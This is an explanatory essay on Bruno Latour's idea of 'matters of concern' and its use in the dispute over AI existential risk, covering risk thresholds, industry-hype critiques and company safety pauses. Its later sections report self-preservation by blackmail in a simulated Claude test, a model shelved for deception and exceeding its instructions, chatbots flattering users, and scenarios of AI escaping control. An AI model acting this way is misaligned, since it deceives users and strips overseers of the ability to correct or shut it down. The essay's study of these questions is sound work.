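# Bruno Latour's "matters of concern" and the dispute over AI risk

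## What Latour argued in 2004

The French sociologist Bruno Latour (1947–2022) used the term "matter of concern" for a fact or object considered together with everything that made it and keeps it in existence. He set out the idea in a 2004 essay on what had gone wrong with academic criticism of science. Researchers have since used it in the dispute over the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), including existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. The essay is mostly about global warming, a space shuttle and a war, and discusses computers only in its last pages.

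Latour helped to found science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how scientific knowledge and technology are made, and by whom. His first well-known book, *Laboratory Life* (1979), written with Steve Woolgar, described how facts are constructed in a scientific laboratory. In *A Locus of Care*, his obituary essay on Latour, the philosopher Justin E. H. Smith describes the method as studying scientists at work with the tools one would use to study artists, and treating their rivalries, networks and ideology as part of science. Latour is also associated with actor-network theory, which explains an action by tracing the humans and non-humans that jointly produce it. Many readers took "constructed" to mean "made up", and in the 1990s Latour became a target in the "science wars", a quarrel between scientists and the people who studied them.

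### Luntz's advice

Latour (2004), in *Why Has Critique Run Out of Steam?*, starts with a March 2003 New York Times editorial that quoted Frank Luntz, a Republican strategist, on global warming. Luntz conceded that "the scientific debate is closing against us". He advised his party to keep making the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue, because voters would change their views once they believed scientists had settled the matter.

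Latour recognised the phrase because he too had made the lack of certainty a primary issue, hoping to free the public from claims that experts had declared natural and final too soon. Now people he called dangerous extremists were using the same argument against evidence that could save lives. He also cited a bestselling French book that denied a plane had hit the Pentagon, a neighbour in his village who thought him naive for believing that terrorists had attacked the United States, and the philosopher Jean Baudrillard's claim that the Twin Towers had, in effect, collapsed under the nihilism of capitalism. Latour even saw a resemblance between conspiracy theories and the classroom version of Pierre Bourdieu's sociology. Both, he argued, start by disbelieving people's stated motives and then invoke a powerful hidden agent, such as the CIA in his neighbour's case or "society" and "capitalism"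 in academic work.

Little of this is evidence that science studies armed the deniers. Latour speaks of cues and nagging doubts, and he does not show that Luntz had read any STS. Smith finds the influence implausible. He says academia cannot be both destructive and impotent, and he thinks it is plainly impotent. The philosopher Raphael Sassower (2022), in *Why Does Latour the Postmodern Critic Still Matter?*, is readier to believe in the influence, and points to lawyers who defended polluting companies by stressing uncertainty and the gap between correlation and cause. He also thinks Latour's swipe at Baudrillard is unfair. It works only if "social construction" means complete fabrication, which is the misreading Latour wants to correct. The essay shows that two kinds of argument are similar in form. Whether one caused the other is a separate historical question, and most of the rest of the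 essay does not depend on the answer.

### The fact position and the fairy position

Latour traces the trouble to the way critics handle objects. He estimates, without offering a count, that two moves account for 90 percent of the critical writing of his day.

Latour describes two positions a critic can take toward someone who prays. In what he calls the *fairy position*, the critic says that the god does nothing and that believers project onto it their own wishes or the power of society. In the *fact position*, the critic tells the same person that their conduct is determined by forces they cannot see, such as economic structure, class, gender or, for some critics, genes. The critic treats these forces as beyond question and never asks how anyone established them. The believer is therefore told they are wrong both times, first for crediting the god with power and then for thinking themselves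 free.

The two moves contradict each other, since the first treats people as doing everything and objects as doing nothing, and the second does the reverse. Latour says critics don't notice this because they never apply both moves to the same object. They debunk religion, popular culture and art as projections, and they use economics, sociology or genetics as the solid causes that explain them. They are ordinary realists about the few things they love, such as Shakespeare or bird-watching, and nobody would accept either treatment of those things. Latour mentions the God to whom he prays and the colon cancer he had been fighting, and says that neither position, nor any mixture of the two, could account for them.

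STS upset the arrangement because the objects it studied could not be kept on one list. Latour admits that he and his colleagues at first tried the critic's tools on science, and he reports that the tools failed. Nobody gets far by explaining gravitation or a neurotransmitter as a projection. The fact position also fails once one looks at how scientists work, since a critic can explain aggression by genes only by leaving out geneticists' disputes about what genes do. Latour concludes that scientific objects are too strong to be fetishes and too weak to be indisputable causes. He extends this conclusion to gods and works of art, which also "make you do things".

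So he proposes a third position, the *fair position*, in which an object is neither a projection nor an unquestionable cause. He introduces it with a pun and describes it mainly by what it rules out. Its positive content is in his discussion of things.

### Things as assemblies

In many European languages, the word for "thing" is tied to an old word for an assembly. Iceland's parliament is still called the Althing, and Scandinavia has places called Ding or Thing where people once met to settle disputes. The same word therefore names both an object beyond argument and a meeting where people argue. Latour takes the etymology from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who used it to distinguish a handmade jug, a true thing that gathers a world around it, from a mere industrial object such as a can of Coke. Latour keeps the vocabulary but rejects the distinction, which he attributes to prejudice.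 He asks what would happen if one described the objects of science and technology as richly as Heidegger described his jug. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which someone who wants to refute a relativist can kick a plain rock, but dolomite, a rock with a long and complicated scientific history, does not suit that purpose.

Latour took his main cases from two television broadcasts of February 2003. One covered the space shuttle Columbia, which had broken up on its return to Earth. For Latour, the shuttle had until then been an object in the full sense, mastered, taken for granted and of little interest to the press. Then thousands of people searched the mud for debris and laid it out in a hall as evidence for an inquiry, and everything that had held the shuttle together became visible at once. *What Is the Style of Matters of Concern?*, two lectures Latour gave in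 Amsterdam in 2005, returns to the case and adds that the shuttle makes no sense as an object outside the troubled organisation of NASA, though engineering drawings of the shuttle have no place for NASA.

On the other channel, the United Nations was debating a military strike against Iraq. An assembly was trying to turn a mass of people, opinions and disputed proofs into one solid object, a decision that everyone would have to accept. This was the reverse of the Columbia case, in which an object had become an assembly. Latour noticed how puzzled the participants were about what kind of proof to give and how accurate it had to be. He treats the two cases as opposite ends of the path by which matters of fact emerge from matters of concern.

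The Iraq case is a warning, though Latour does not spell it out, that gathering people around a claim does not by itself make it true. The governments that wanted the war went ahead without the agreement they had sought, and inspectors later found no stockpiles of the weapons that were supposed to justify it. How the gathering is conducted therefore matters a great deal, but the essay addresses this only with a passing reference to "due process".

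### What a matter of concern is

For Latour, a *matter of fact* is a claim or object presented as settled and independent of the people, instruments and institutions that established it. He defines a *matter of concern* most plainly in the Amsterdam lectures, as what a matter of fact becomes when one adds "its whole scenography", as a spectator might look away from the stage to the machinery of the theatre. The machinery stands for the *gathering*, which is all the participants, human and non-human, that bring a thing into existence and maintain it.

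Latour calls matters of fact "very partial" renderings of matters of concern, so the two terms are not opposites and do not divide the world into certain and doubtful parts. A drawing of a building's front may be accurate in every line, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the whole building.

A matter of concern can be a settled question, though the term is often taken to mean one on which experts still disagree. Stated as a matter of fact, global warming is the claim that human emissions are warming the planet, whether you like it or not. Described as a matter of concern, the same claim comes with the weather stations, satellites, ice cores and computer models behind it, the scientists who compare their results, the governments that pay for the measurements, the people whose coasts or harvests are at stake, and Luntz's clients, who would like the claim to go away. Nothing on this list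 makes the warming less certain, and several items are the reason for being certain. Latour wants to add to the description of the claim, whereas Luntz advised taking away from it by telling the public that the evidence was incomplete.

Latour is partly to blame for the gloss. In the Amsterdam lectures, he calls matters of concern "disputable", in contrast with indisputable matters of fact. But a disputable claim is open to challenge and has an answer ready, which is different from being in doubt. He says in the same passage that the facts "still have to be there". In his abstract of the 2004 essay, he holds out the prospect of public proofs even though facts are no longer indisputable. The word "concern" is also misleading, since in English it suggests worry. A note to the Spanish translation reports that Latour wanted the phrase understood through Heidegger's *Dinge*, "things", and "matters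 of fact" in John Locke's sense.

The lectures also set four conditions that a description in this style has to meet:

- It has to say for whom the thing matters. Matters of fact are supposed to interest nobody in particular and yet to win arguments.
- The thing has to be "liked", an odd word that Latour aims at the phrase "whether you like it or not". Thumping the table does not end a dispute, which has to run until the parties reach closure.
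- It has to be populated, with the participants in view, as NASA is missing from the drawings of the shuttle.
- It has to account for durability. Facts last because people keep them up, much as they back up a hard disk, and somebody pays for the upkeep.

The second condition allows for closure, so a matter of concern can be a closed question.

Latour does not reconcile two of his claims about objects. He writes that things must first be gathered "in order to exist later as what stands apart", which makes the solid object the normal result of a successful assembly. A few pages later he calls objects gatherings that have failed. The most charitable reading may be that an object fails when people forget or hide what holds it up, as they had with Columbia, but he does not say so.

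### Turing's paper

Latour's model for the criticism he wants is the 1950 paper in which the mathematician Alan Turing asked whether machines can think. Although computing is associated with formal rules, Latour finds this founding text of the field full of metaphors, theology and extrasensory perception. He argues that even the computer needed a bewildering variety of matters of concern to exist.

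Latour quotes at length Turing's answer to Ada Lovelace, who had objected that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. Turing compares an idea put into a mind with a neutron shot into an atomic pile. The disturbance dies away if the pile is below critical size, but otherwise grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thinks most minds are subcritical and give back less than one idea for each they receive, while a few produce a whole theory. He then asks whether a machine could be made supercritical. Latour concludes that "we don't master what we, ourselves, have fabricated", and in a footnote he cites Turing's admission that machines often take him by surprise.

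Latour was punning on "critical" in these pages. He wanted critics who, like the supercritical pile, give out more ideas than they take in. He was not making a prophecy about AI, though readers who come from the AI debate may be tempted to find one. Turing's surprise is also milder than it sounds, since he attributes it largely to his own hurried and slipshod calculations. The general point that building a machine doesn't guarantee knowing what it will do still applies to AI, but Latour makes it about everything people make.

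### Recantation or refinement

Some readers took the essay as an admission of error. *The philosophy of Bruno Latour part II* (2011), a blog post, describes Latour as questioning the fundamental premises of most of his career. He does ask whether he was wrong to help invent science studies, but he answers that he is "not trying to reverse course" and will not give up being a constructivist. Smith accepts this answer and calls the essay an honest update to a consistent approach.

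Smith is closer to the text, with one reservation. Latour does admit a mistake, in the first person singular. He had believed that the only effective way to criticise a fact was to move away from it, towards the conditions that made it possible, when he should have moved closer. He gives up that method but keeps the doctrine that facts are made. In an interview with the journal Science, excerpted in *Latour's "new mission"* (2017), he also admitted to a fault of manner, saying that he was never against science but that it had felt good to put scientists down a little. Sassower is less forgiving. He follows the word "we" through the essay and finds that Latour includes himself in the group when it deserves credit but not when it deserves blame.

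### Does the description weaken the fact?

Latour himself raises the most damaging objection. He says that whenever scholars of science trace an object back to its gathering, they "always appear to weaken" it. They mean to add to its reality but seem to subtract from it, and he compares them to a clumsy waiter whose dishes slide off a slanted table.

He gives two explanations. The first is guilt by association. Readers have seen what critics do to religion and art, and they expect the same for physics. The second is what the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called the bifurcation of nature, a picture dating from the seventeenth century in which the real world consists of matter in motion and the mind adds colour, meaning and value. Anyone who thinks this way will treat the history of a fact as another addition, and so see it only as decoration or contamination. Whitehead replied that the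 red glow of a sunset is as much a part of nature as the electric waves scientists use to explain it. Latour wants the same standing for the laboratory and the people in it.

This explains why description can seem to weaken a result, but it does not show that description always strengthens one, which surely depends on what the description turns up. The full story is the best argument for a result that rests on many instruments and on rival teams who would have been glad to refute one another, but it will and should weaken a result that rests on one laboratory and a sponsor with a stake in the answer. Latour writes as if a faithful description would always add reality. A safer claim is that it lets people see how much support a result has.

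A difficulty that is harder to remove is that Latour often doesn't specify what keeps a thing going and what keeps people convinced of it. By 2018 he was arguing, in a magazine profile quoted in Long Now's *Bruno Latour Mounts a Defense of Science*, that facts stay robust only with the support of a common culture, trusted institutions and more or less reliable media. This is plausible if "robust" means that people go on believing the facts, but false if it means that the facts stay true, since the planet warms whatever the media report. The physicist Alan Sokal, whose 1996 hoax article had embarrassed the journal *Social Text*, made this complaint about the profile in *Alan Sokal writes* (2018), objecting that blurring facts with assertions of fact undermines clear thinking about the problem. Latour had criticized matters of fact on much the same grounds, because in his view they confuse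 what exists with how we know it. Sokal's distinction is sound, and it is compatible with the idea of a matter of concern as long as whoever describes the gathering says which participants sustain the thing itself and which sustain belief in it.

### The reply from discourse research

Some scholars who had spent their careers on the kind of work Latour attacked did not accept that it was finished. In *Has Critique Run Out of Steam?*, a manuscript from about 2016, the German sociologist Reiner Keller defends discourse research, which studies how a society's language and institutions produce what counts as knowledge. He reads Latour as saying that critique is pointless because everyone now knows that facts have a history. Keller disagrees because people and institutions still present the world as if it could not be otherwise, and somebody has to do the slow work of showing how a given arrangement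 came about. Without that work, he says, turning a matter of fact into a matter of concern is a conjuring trick.

This reading of Latour is a little unfair. He wanted to renew criticism, and he called for an inquiry with the tools of anthropology, history and sociology, which sounds much like Keller's own work. But Keller is right that Latour hardly explains in the essay how to carry out this inquiry, or how a researcher finds the participants whom nobody has mentioned.

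His stronger point concerns what happens after the parties to a dispute are brought together. The proposal reminds him of Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who wanted all the parties to argue on equal terms until the better argument won. Habermas at least told them to keep claims of fact separate from claims about norms and from reports of feeling. Latour brings the parties together but gives them no further guidance. They are also unequal, because the money and expertise needed to produce evidence are unevenly spread. An assembly that ignores this may only add new voices to a contest that the powerful were already winning.

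Keller reports a related criticism by María Puig de la Bellacasa, who proposed in 2011 to speak of "matters of care". She discussed Latour's example of an angry environmentalist confronting the owners of large cars, in which he counsels respect for the owners' concerns. She objected that respect here becomes a reason for the critic to quieten down. Some concerns deserve more weight than others, and some belong to people or things that others neglect. In the 2004 essay, Latour asks only that nobody limit the number of participants in advance. This admits both the environmentalist and the car owners but gives neither side grounds for saying its claim should count for more.

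## AI risk as a fact, and AI risk as a projection

The fact and fairy positions that Latour saw critics switching between have counterparts in the argument over whether AI could wipe out humanity. Some people treat the danger as a fact, which exists or doesn't whatever anyone says about it, so that only evidence and argument count. Others treat talk of extinction as a projection, a story that serves the people who spread it. The parallel is loose because Latour's critic never asked how anyone had established that the hidden forces existed, whereas people who think AI is dangerous usually argue for that view, and some of their arguments are about how to act under uncertainty.

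### How improbable a catastrophe has to be

In 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI posed risks today, and described warnings of extinction as fearmongering. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, thought this close to reckless. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2024) answers with the risk-management rule that the worse a failure would be, the less probable it must be before anyone may disregard it. He objects that Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to rule out an AI catastrophe with the certainty that the stakes demand, though he takes no side on whether AI will cause one.

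A simple calculation, which Price does not make himself, shows how strong the rule is. If the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive is one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. "Expected" means an average over many imagined repetitions, since in any single one either everybody dies or nobody does. The space shuttle Challenger carried seven people when it exploded in 1986, and NASA's engineers put the chance of a catastrophic failure at about 1 in 100 launches, which comes to 0.07 expected deaths per launch. The extinction in the example is 10,000 times less likely than the shuttle failure, yet it has more than 100,000 times as many expected deaths. In general, someone who ignores only risks with fewer than *L* expected deaths can ignore a threat to *N* people only if its probability is below *L*/*N*. If *L* is 8 and *N* is 8 billion, that threshold is one in a billion.

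Price uses commercial aviation as his yardstick. With roughly 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, the risk of a serious accident is around one in 10 million per flight. He suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from AI that threatens the species, though even that limit would mean 800 expected deaths.

Price also borrows an argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid sending home a patient who is having a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both, who has to prove what depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Wrongly dismissing a real danger from AI could mean losing everything, so Price puts the heavier burden of proof on those who would dismiss it.

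This is convincing as a rule about what deserves attention. It is less useful for deciding what to do, because slowing AI down also has expected harms. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, every month of delay would also lead to deaths, and a full calculation would have to include them.

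### Where the probabilities come from

Critics object that a figure such as one in a million has no basis, because nobody can run trials of human extinction. Price replies that ordinary engineering differs only in degree, since NASA had no large statistical trials of the shuttle either. Because even doing nothing is a choice, risk managers regularly have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' judgement.

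The shuttle example only partly supports him. NASA's management said it aimed for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers' estimate was a thousand times higher, so even people who could examine the hardware disagreed enormously. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in the loss of the shuttle, which suggests that the engineers were about right. But the engineers who warned against launching Challenger had designed the system whose failure they predicted. Price concedes that no one was in that position with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks.

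The objection weakens the arithmetic most. The expected death toll is 8 million if the probability is 1 in 1,000, but less than a hundredth of one death if it is one in a trillion. An expert who cannot say which probability is closer to the truth provides no basis for applying the rule.

A related worry is called Pascal's mugging. If people act on tiny probabilities of huge losses, a stranger can get them to do almost anything by threatening a large enough loss. Price accepts the point and says that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. He adds that the probabilities they claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may well be true, but the case then depends more on the experts than on multiplying probabilities by losses, and the opposing view largely attacks the experts' motives.

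### Selling doubt and selling danger

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making, published a blunt version of that attack in April 2026. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) starts at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where American cigarette executives met in December 1953 to discuss the scientific findings against smoking. They decided to call for more research instead of fighting the findings directly, and other industries copied them. According to Kayser-Bril, Meta and YouTube still used this method in a 2026 court case about addictive design. He argues that AI companies have found a new method, which is to flood the debate with future dangers, something even the nuclear industry never tried.

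Kayser-Bril thinks warnings of extinction served AI companies well in 2023. European legislators were negotiating the AI Act and discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Elon Musk and other executives then called for a moratorium on new language models, which he says none of them observed. In his view, talk of losing civilisation made present harms look small and presented the companies as the only ones able to control what they had built. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

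Luntz told his party to cast doubt on a danger, whereas the companies in this account advertise one. Both would aim to delay rules on harms that people can already document. Anyone could check Luntz's advice against the climate evidence, and he had himself admitted that the evidence was turning against his party's position. A warning about machines that do not exist yet is harder to test, and the companies know more about their machines than anyone who might test it.

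Kayser-Bril also has much less proof of intent than there is for Luntz, who wrote his advice down. Kayser-Bril raises the possibility that chief executives met secretly in 2023, then says it is more likely that they saw how powerful the story was and used it. The one precedent he offers concerns a single man, ten years earlier. He accuses Musk of promoting the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block a Californian railway.

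The history better fits a weaker claim, that companies took advantage of an existing fear. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who share much of Kayser-Bril's suspicion, note that Musk was already calling AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, years before the AI Act. They also describe SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft after gathering signatures for a well-known statement on extinction. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable, so a group warning of extinction was seeking the kind of law that such warnings are said to prevent.

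Kayser-Bril, on the other side, looks back with approval to a time when "AI risks" meant proven ones. This position has an awkward resemblance too, since tobacco executives also wanted governments to act only on what was proven. The resemblance doesn't align him with them, just as sharing a form of argument with Luntz didn't make Latour responsible for him, but it does mean that an argument's form cannot show whose side it serves.

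### Eighty-one papers

Bareis and colleagues take a slower approach than Kayser-Bril. They set out to find what academic papers must assume to make an AI catastrophe look plausible. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for articles that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". The search found 233 entries, or 188 without duplicates. They discarded 78 after reading the abstracts. At least two of them then read each remaining paper, and they discarded another 29, which left 81.

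Bareis and colleagues found that many of these papers define AI by a contest with human beings, from Turing's imitation game to chess and Go, and treat success in such contests as a sign of general intelligence. A considerable share assume that AI will become conscious or sentient, often treating this as only a matter of time, although philosophers and neuroscientists dispute whether it could. Dates and probabilities are common. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving within a few years. Bareis and colleagues think such figures create an impression of precision that gives an author the standing of an expert. They found almost no discussion of chips, money, infrastructure or ownership, and the papers present AI as an agent that grows more capable by itself.

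They conclude that most of these futures are "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones, and that policymakers should not prioritize them.

The sample limits how far the findings generalize. The authors acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, and that critics of the extinction scenario seem to publish outside the two databases. The authors mostly describe how common an assumption is with words like "many" and "few", so a reader cannot tell whether sentience appears in 20 papers or 50. The search also predates what AI companies and outside testers have learned about newer models since September 2024.

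Reviewing assumptions can still be useful. If a paper's conclusion depends on machines becoming conscious, and the paper gives no reason to expect that, it should not make anyone more worried. It should not make them less worried either, since a true conclusion can have bad arguments in its favour. The danger may also not depend on that assumption. Price describes the main concern as being that an AGI might pursue the goals people gave it in ways they did not intend, which does not require consciousness.

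The missing background could raise the risk as easily as lower it. A shortage of chips would slow development, while a race between companies might lead them to skip precautions. Leggett's account of corporate power, one of the few in the sample, would not reassure readers. It describes the corporate market as a machine that already manipulates people and has no goal except a return on capital.

Some of the claims about constraints can be tested. David Thorstad, a philosopher whose paper Bareis and colleagues praise, doubts that machine intelligence can grow explosively because hardware progress is slowing and research is yielding less for the same effort. In late 2026 the nonprofit METR examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the gain to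 help from AI, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The estimate covers one company over one year and does not establish explosive growth, but it counts against the expectation of diminishing returns.

Thorstad also says that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This is compatible with Price's low bar, because Thorstad is talking about what it takes to believe that machine intelligence will run away from us, and Price about what it takes to ignore the possibility. Someone can reasonably neither believe it nor ignore it. Bareis and colleagues themselves write that these futures can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged more or less plausible. If so, calling them wishful worries means judging their plausibility to be low, and Price would want to know whether it is low enough to ignore them.

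### Two decisions to hold back

If extinction talk is a sales strategy, as critics charge, we would roughly expect companies to talk about the danger but give up little because of it. The moratorium of 2023 fits this expectation, but events in the second half of 2026 are harder to interpret.

In August OpenAI paused some of its model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough to carry on. Both were preparing for expected stock market listings, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so two companies with similar financial interests made opposite choices. In late September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had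 gone beyond its instructions without checking back, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Cancelling a launch costs money, but customers do not want a product that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so a company unconcerned about human extinction might have cancelled it too.

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic decided to delay pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay, which he calls very substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

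The AI Futures Project's forecasters were less impressed. Their model predicts a median delay of only 2 to 3 days in dangerous capabilities, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's research continues while the training run is on hold. Anthropic's less conspicuous promise, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during its first 14 days, may matter more. If Anthropic kept this promise throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland's group expects that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks.

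Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though the delay may not have been the only reason. Jeong Seung-pil (2026), in a Korean market report headed *Anthropic soars 16% despite slowing AI development*, points out that the Nasdaq rose 1.45 percent that day and that bargain hunters were probably buying, because the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before. The rise also does not show that Amodei expected it.

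A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would not have made it. By that standard, both decisions are weak evidence. They count against the crudest version of the charge, that the talk never affects what companies do, but not against the suspicion that companies hold back when doing so sacrifices little or helps their reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he wants responsible conduct to win employees and customers, so that competitors have to copy it. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission, but if the strategy works, a believer and an opportunist will be almost impossible to tell apart because they will often do the same thing.

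The charge applies much less well to other people who warn of extinction. Lifland wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible. Olle Häggström, who compares the industry to a car speeding through fog near the Grand Canyon, calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). It is hard to see how these warnings serve Anthropic.

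### What a speaker's interest changes

Even if all the suspicions about Amodei were correct, it would not follow that AI is safe. His motives could explain why he makes claims about AI risk, but whether those claims are true depends on the machines.

A speaker's motive affects how much a listener can learn from a claim. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain model is dangerous, and then an expert raises the alarm. This expert would do so in 80 percent of cases where a model is dangerous and 20 percent of cases where it is not. The alarm is therefore four times as likely if the model is dangerous, so the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31 percent. If the alarm came instead from an executive who would raise it 80 percent of the time in either case, the listener would learn nothing from it, and the probability should stay at 10 percent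 rather than fall to zero.

Kayser-Bril's argument may be most useful for judging a manufacturer's warnings about its own product. People give such warnings extra weight because they seem to go against the manufacturer's interest. If he is right that they attract investors or keep regulators away, they deserve no extra weight. That removes one reason for believing in the danger, but it doesn't affect test results that outsiders can repeat.

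### Turning the suspicion around

Latour complained that critics did not treat their own favourite facts with the suspicion they applied to everyone else's. Price asks people who dismiss the danger whether they have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong. He is easier on those who warn of it. He vouches for them as leading scientists, mentions that one of them gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, and cites a survey for their probabilities, but he does not examine how any of them arrived at a number. He also advises decision-makers to ignore attacks on a messenger's motives unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. That rule is sensible, and it would help if he applied it to executives who have shares to sell.

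Kayser-Bril is uneven in the other direction. He says the extinction claim owes more to *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than to facts, but then attributes several years of European policy to a corporate strategy, though he has no document showing that the strategy existed. In Latour's terms, he puts the danger in the fairy position, as a projection, and the strategy in the fact position, as a real cause.

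Bareis and colleagues come closer to passing. They chose their databases to guarantee rigour, and by the end they ask whether citation scores reward sensational claims. They also give readers a checklist, which includes whether an author has a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. But they state as background fact that powerful companies hype AGI to raise their own value, and they never apply the checklist to papers about present harms, whose authors compete for the same attention and money.

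GPT-6.1 Astra would be a good case for Latour's test. Someone who thinks like Price can take the model's deception as evidence of danger, while someone like Kayser-Bril can take the announcement as publicity. To apply the test, both would have to examine what OpenAI's staff counted as deception and whether anyone outside the company could repeat the measurement.

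## AI risk as an assembled concern

A third way of treating AI risk, which corresponds to Latour's fair position, is to ask what would have to come together for an AI system to do serious harm. This gathering, which bears on whether AI is dangerous, includes the model, the people who train it, the company that sells it, the instructions it receives and whoever is in its way. Warnings about AI have their own gathering of experts, tests, institutions and funders, which bears on why people believe AI is dangerous.

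Researchers who work like this on AI seldom rely on Latour's phrase. Some use actor-network theory, and others use controversy mapping, an STS method for recording who disputes what about a technology, where, and with what evidence. In *Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the sociologist Tommaso Venturini, who published with Latour, calls generative AI "the matter of concern in digital societies". He closes with a passage from the 2004 essay, but his argument comes mainly from actor-network theory.

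### Shovels and chess computers

Latour wrote very little about AI. Venturini found only one paper, a 1998 dialogue with the novelist Richard Powers about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Powers thought that a machine that passed would cast doubt on human thinking, since people might be cheating in the same way. Latour was unimpressed and asked Powers to imagine a Turing test for shovelling. Anyone can tell a labourer from an earth-moving machine, because the machine shifts tons and the labourer only kilos, and nobody would build the machine otherwise. People want machines that are unequal to them, and Latour could not see why this should mean they are "escaping us, and dominating us".

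He also objected that the test sets a lone human against a lone machine, when neither exists. A year earlier, he had described the match in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov as humanity in one form against humanity in another. Kasparov drew on centuries of chess tradition, and Deep Blue relied on the records of human games and an enormous amount of programmers' work.

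Venturini applies this to generative AI, which needs text from internet users, chips first designed for graphics, investors with cheap money, and workers, many badly paid, who prepare the data. "Unsupervised" learning only moves the human work elsewhere. When early models trained on the web reproduced its racism, developers added more people to rate the answers. He concludes that AI will not escape its creators, because in the history of technology "nothing ever breaks free from anything".

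Venturini sees the danger in the industry that AI is joining. Online platforms make their money from advertising, so they favour whatever holds attention. He expects people to use generative AI to make material that recommendation algorithms will spread, and the most popular results to influence the training of later models. Addressing this danger requires laws, economic incentives and political pressure, whereas people who fear a rogue machine look for an engineering fix or a way to switch it off.

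### Dependence is not control

People are not safe from AI systems just because those systems depend on them. A dictator depends on soldiers, farmers and tax collectors, and can still have any of them shot. Their support protects them only if enough of them can withdraw it together and realise in time that they should. The same would be true of an AI system that hospitals, banks and power companies had come to rely on. Its operators could switch it off, but they would suffer serious losses by doing so and might wait too long.

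Venturini is right to doubt that a present-day machine could exist without any human support. But the usual worry about loss of control is only that a machine might do things that the people responsible for it do not want and cannot stop, and a machine that depends on humans could do that. His argument does count against one scenario, in which a machine kills everyone while it still needs them to run the power stations. That machine would soon stop working, so a machine that planned ahead would have reason to wait until other machines could run the stations. But existential risk also includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which could happen while people were still running the power stations.

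Venturini's argument also has a problem of method. Latour asked that nobody limit the participants in advance, yet Venturini calls the creature that overpowers its creator a myth before tracing any of its network. Thorstad's scepticism is much easier to argue with than Venturini's general rule about technology. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) identifies a strong form of instrumental convergence as the premise behind the argument that AI will seek power. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Thorstad examines the leading defences of this claim and argues that none establishes it in a strong enough form. Someone who disagrees can try to repair one of those defences, and new experiments could bear on the claim.

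### Can a chatbot seek power?

*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article in the sociology journal *Thesis Eleven*, starts from the same theory but makes a very different claim, that non-humans can seek power. It adds this to Latour's list of what non-humans can do to others, such as authorise, encourage or block them. By seeking power, the article means that non-humans tend to extend what they already do in ways that would later increase their ability to act or their control over others. Chatbots fit this description because they flatter users, retain what people tell them and encourage a dependence that produces more data and more use.

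Latour required anyone who says that something acts to point to observable traces of the action, but a catastrophe that has not happened leaves none. The article addresses this gap by treating present traces as signs of where an actor may be heading. Safety researchers do something similar when they extrapolate from a test.

The definition, however, is so wide that tanks, submarines and regulations also seek power under it, and it is hard to say how much of a chatbot's flattery to attribute to the chatbot and how much to the company that profits. The article is also inconsistent about AI takeover, which it treats as a fantasy of the supernatural. It dismisses the result of a simulated test in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, on the grounds that the model was reproducing patterns in human text and had no motive. But the proposed definition does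 not require a motive, so a model that acts to avoid replacement would seem to qualify as seeking power, wherever its words came from.

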